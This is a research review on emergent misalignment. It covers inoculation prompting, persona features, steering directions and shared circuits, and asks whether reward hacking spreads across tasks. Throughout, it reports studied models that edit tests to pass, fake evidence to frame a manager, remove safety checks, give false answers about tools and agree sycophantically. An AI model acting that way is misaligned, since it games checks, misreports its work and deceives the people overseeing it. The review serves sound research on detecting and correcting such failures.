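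The method can also work when a model keeps cheating. Jose and Stastny trained a model with a prompt saying "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat nearly every time, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. So a model can learn to edit tests without behaving worse on other tasks. But Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from such prompts in their models, and the highest rates of misbehaviour in two of their tests came from runs that used them.

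Telling a model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable has a different effect from training it to believe so. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across five runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across four runs without them.

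Other documents did change what spread. One set described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither reading these documents nor learning to cheat had much effect on the model's own ethical answers, but a model that did both gave significantly more answers based on consequences. Jose and Stastny think it is fairly easy to create a new association with documents but hard to break an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character that the model has picked up from ordinary text. The effects that spread from a lesson therefore depend on what the model already associates with it, and asking the model for its opinion of cheating is a poor way to learn what those associations are.

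Inoculation can also leave behind cues like those Dubiński and colleagues found. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, together with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the same format as those facts. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most copies of the model, but adding the instruction back brought the rate close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training prompts, and prompts that negated the instruction often still brought out misaligned behaviour.

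The model is therefore responding partly to a resemblance between prompts and not only to what they mean. (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that bring back the most bad behaviour are also closer to the original in the model's internal activity.)

### The same misreading or a change of character?

Suppose an assistant learns to edit tests and then gets worse with calendars. If it is asked to remove clashes and deletes the clashing meetings, the same misreading has recurred. If it sends insulting invitations, it has changed more broadly, but this wouldn't count as a misreading because no plausible reading of the request calls for insults.

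Emergent misalignment from insecure code looks more like a broad change of character than a recurring misreading, because a model that recommends a crime when asked how to make money quickly hasn't misread the question. The experiments on sycophancy and code gaming look more like a recurring misreading, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models show that cheating can spread without a change of character.

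In the colleague scenario, the assistant may frame a manager because it learned to fake success or because it seeks power. The company will expand the assistant's role if someone catches the manager breaking the rules, and the assistant can fake the evidence much as it faked a passing test. The first explanation may be why Olmo 7B framed the manager so often when its answers to general questions were hardly ever misaligned. But the expanded role also gives the assistant more influence, so a power-seeking model would behave the same way. A version in which the fake evidence helped only the user would separate the two explanations.

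A broad change of character needn't be uniform, either. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, 15 training runs made a model misaligned or less truthful, and only five did both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and warns that a single rate can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour. So even the most dramatic results don't establish that one wrong goal causes everything a model does badly.

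Some evidence suggests that susceptibility depends more on the model than on the task. In ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, either insecure code and bad medical advice both reduced truthfulness or neither did. With so few models, the pattern falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

### Does deliberate training resemble an honest ambiguity?

Most of these experiments use thousands of examples of plainly bad behaviour. Their results may exaggerate what an ordinary misreading would do, because people who give an assistant an unclear request aren't trying to teach it to misbehave. The control with a legitimate purpose supports that suspicion, since training on the same code did much less harm when the request included an innocent reason for it.

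Honest mistakes also seem to have less effect than deliberate ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models trained on good and bad answers written by people. Those trained on bad answers were only slightly more misaligned, and not consistently. Their misaligned answers were less malicious than those of models trained on deliberately wrong synthetic answers, and some were close to incoherent.

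But training data doesn't have to show bad intentions to make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues trained models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models became somewhat misaligned too, while models trained on popular tastes didn't. The researchers suspect that the training still gives the model an impression of malice. It could also be teaching the model to give answers that most people would dislike.

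Two experiments by Wichers and colleagues come closer to real ambiguity, because the training examples fit both the intended lesson and a wrong one. In one, a small Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The model could learn to judge the whole review or just to look for mentions of ambiance. When the researchers tested it on reviews with the pattern reversed, it was much less accurate than a model trained on data without the pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy.

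In the other experiment, users proposed answers to problems about common divisors, and a small Gemma model learned to say the answers were right before working through the solution. The users in the training examples were always right, so the examples fitted both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree". The trained model often agreed with wrong answers. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced this habit on the original kind of problem and on others. But the method was sensitive to wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

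Like the game-playing agent, these models learned a wrong goal from examples that contained no bad behaviour. However, the reviews test only one kind of work, and agreeing with a user about a sum is very different from editing a test. A more direct experiment would train an assistant on calendars in which every clash is a duplicate entry, so that deleting one is always right. Testers would then give it calendars with real clashes, along with some failing programs. If it deleted real meetings, it would have learned the wrong goal. If it also edited more tests than a copy trained on calendars with real clashes, the wrong goal would have spread to programming from examples that were ambiguous but contained no bad behaviour.

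## What inside a model could link its failures or keep them apart?

If training an assistant to edit tests also makes it delete meetings, something inside the model must connect the two. A single internal feature may govern how the assistant interprets all requests, for example by making it favour whatever makes a goal look met. Or the assistant may have learned a separate shortcut for each kind of work, and the training happened to strengthen both.

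Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the feature. Suppose an assistant misreads 30% of coding goals and 30% of calendar goals, and removing the feature stops the coding misreadings. If the same feature causes the calendar misreadings, their rate should also fall towards zero. If a separate shortcut causes them, the rate should stay at 30%. A fall to 15% would suggest that the feature accounts for about half of the calendar misreadings.

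Strengthening the feature should raise both rates if the feature is shared, and only the coding rate if it isn't. Like training that adds a habit, strengthening the feature is a weaker test than removing it, because it shows only what the feature can cause.

### Activations, directions and steering

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. Qwen2.5-14B, a model used in several of these experiments, has 48 layers, and each list contains 5,120 numbers.

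A direction is a pattern of change in the numbers. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over examples with some behaviour, then subtract the average over examples without it. If the lists had only two numbers, the average might be (3, 1) when an assistant edits tests and (1, 1) when it repairs the code, so the direction would be (2, 0). Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction from the activations while the model works. Researchers can also delete the part of the activations that lies along the direction, which would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1).

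*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes directions in a model's activations for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Each direction correctly sorted all 20 pairs of examples that the researchers had held back. But a model can represent the difference between a shortcut and honest work without using that representation to choose between them, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's choices change.

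### Persona features

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside it. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 that had become more active on a set of test prompts. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

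The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Weakening it reduced misalignment in copies trained on different subjects, including the one trained on insecure code. This is good evidence that the broad bad behaviour in those copies has a common cause.

The kind of bad behaviour depended on the feature, however. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors.

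The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. This copy scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more willing to remove safety checks and to answer questions that required tools it didn't have. The toxic persona was more active in it than in a copy trained on honest solutions. Yet the feature that did most to increase the removal of safety checks was one for descriptions of crimes, and a deception feature was among the strongest at producing the false answers about tools. Failures that appear together after the same training may therefore depend partly on different features. (The researchers strengthened these features in ordinary GPT-4o, so they showed what the features can do, not that they caused the cheating copy's behaviour.)

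Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a plain-language description of a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure turns the description into two groups of activations, and the vector is the difference between their averages. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or monitor it for unwanted changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team compared a model told to be evil with one told to be kind, and found that narrow training caused broad shifts in character.

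### Copies that went wrong separately

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that become misaligned on different data change in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that they found a direction by comparing activations for aligned and misaligned answers, and that removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned. The directions from different models were also very similar. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

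For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between words) by how far each pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. Three random lists of five would have even one head in common less than once in 1,000 tries.

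Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the model hadn't broken down. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from one model and were trained on bad advice, which made them more likely to go wrong through the same mechanism.

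### General and narrow solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about everything, or only about medicine. Both fit the training data equally well. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found in a 2026 follow-up that such training moves a model more readily towards giving bad advice about everything.

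OpenAI's researchers offer a possible explanation for why training a model on bad medical answers also changes its behavior outside medicine. A model learns many characters from ordinary text, including bad ones, and strengthening a bad one makes the bad medical answers more likely. To confine the change to medicine, the model would have to learn something more, and data with only medical questions doesn't reward that.

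*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides evidence that the characters exist in the model before any harmful training. Nadaf had the original Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since the replies were identical, the differences in activations reflected who the model took to be speaking. The directions of these differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf deleted these directions throughout training on bad data, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

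However, a model can learn to give bad advice in one area with little broader misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found 20 features that controlled misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad financial advice. They then trained new copies on bad examples from six other areas, such as law and careers, and added a penalty whenever one of those features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. With a strong penalty, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the bad advice the copies were trained to give became only about 4% less frequent.

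With longer training, the broad misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could also control it, and blocking those too kept it lower. This makes the removal test harder to interpret, because if the assistant starts deleting meetings again after further training, a different internal mechanism may be producing the same habit. The habit's return would not prove that the calendar failures had a separate cause all along.

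### Corrections that carry over

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tests the case most like the assistant that edits tests and deletes meetings. The researchers found steering directions that reduced cheating on the impossible programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, then applied them to 400 requests in ordinary language from *School of Reward Hacks*. Cheating fell by a large amount there too, which suggests that cheating in the two settings shares at least part of its cause. However, the most effective kind of steering used some new directions tailored to the second set of requests, so its success is weaker evidence of a shared cause.

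Further training on one subject can also correct a model's behavior in others. In OpenAI's study, 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.5%, nearly as low as the 0.1% reached after the same amount of training on secure code. The health training removed most of the misalignment that had spread beyond coding, but at the end of the experiment that copy of the model still wrote more insecure code than the copy trained on secure code.

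Askin and colleagues tested this more widely by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They made models misaligned on one combination, then trained them on good answers from another. Good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero. A little good data may be enough to restore the good behaviour these models had before their harmful training, but an assistant that has always misread a certain kind of request has no such behaviour to restore.

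### Evidence for separate causes

The shared direction depends on the form of the training data. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, the directions for bad medical advice and for the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

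Removing a direction found in a different model could also make misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is one comparison in one model, and the reason for the increase is unclear. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a single direction for misalignment in all kinds of work. The mismatch is between code and ordinary language, and the calendar example depends on a link between those two.

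Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread less between tasks than between subjects. For example, a model that learned to give harmful summaries of medical texts would be more likely to give harmful summaries of financial texts than harmful medical advice. This may be partly because some requests, such as summarising a page of mathematics, leave little room for a harmful answer.

Askin and colleagues' artificial experiment avoids that problem and is closer to a case of real ambiguity. They trained a small model on sequences in which each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first step or the last. Once the model had learned to prefer one answer everywhere, they retrained it to give the other for one task in one subject. The new preference carried over to other subjects but much less to other tasks. However, the tasks had different pairs of answers, so the model had no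 common reading, such as "take the quickest way", to carry over.

A shared feature can also stay inactive until a cue appears. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models had learned "conditional personas". A tester who looked for such a feature only in ordinary calendar requests might miss it.

Steering often transfers poorly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that directions for some writing styles worked much less well in summaries and emails than in the setting where the researchers found them. Earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that even slightly rewording the prompt could make steering fail, and that strong steering made the text worse.

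Failed transfer doesn't prove separate causes, because some tasks respond weakly to any steering. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how to make models' written reasoning more faithful, the result depended mainly on the task where researchers applied a direction and much less on the task where they had found it. Some directions transferred without resembling each other. An experiment that applies a direction found in coding to calendar tasks should therefore also test one found in calendar tasks. If neither has any effect, the experiment provides no evidence about a shared cause.

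Failures on different tasks may also be only partly linked inside a model. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that in robot-control models, steering learned on one task tended to help more on another when the two tasks' activations during failures overlapped more. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.49 in two collections of tasks, so overlap accounted for roughly 9% and 24% of the variation in how much steering helped. However, these were failures to complete a task, not misread goals.

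### Bad character and literal readings

Weakening a toxic persona would probably do nothing for an assistant that deletes clashing meetings, because its mistake doesn't come from malice and it may be polite, honest and eager to help. Even the direction for cheating on programming tasks seems to involve dishonesty. When the researchers steered a model towards it while the model wrote short stories, lies became more common. Removing that direction might help with an adoption failure, in which the assistant knows the user wanted to keep the meetings. It is less likely to help an assistant that sincerely takes "remove the clashes" to mean deleting the meetings.

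Deliberate training on bad examples could also strengthen one shared feature, while an ordinary assistant may pick up its habits from many tasks with different scoring rules. OpenAI's researchers found a less artificial case in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave harmful answers to 7% of the test prompts, mostly in a few narrow areas. Further training on harmless human-written data made such answers up to three times as common, but most were still of the same kinds.

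A direct test would use an ordinary assistant and coding requests that it misreads about half the time. Researchers could compare its activations on failed and successful attempts, find the direction that separates them, and remove that direction while the assistant works on calendars. Some of the calendars should again contain duplicate entries that need deleting. If the assistant kept real meetings but still deleted duplicates, the coding and calendar misreadings would share a cause that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. If it deleted nothing, the direction might only control how readily it deletes things.
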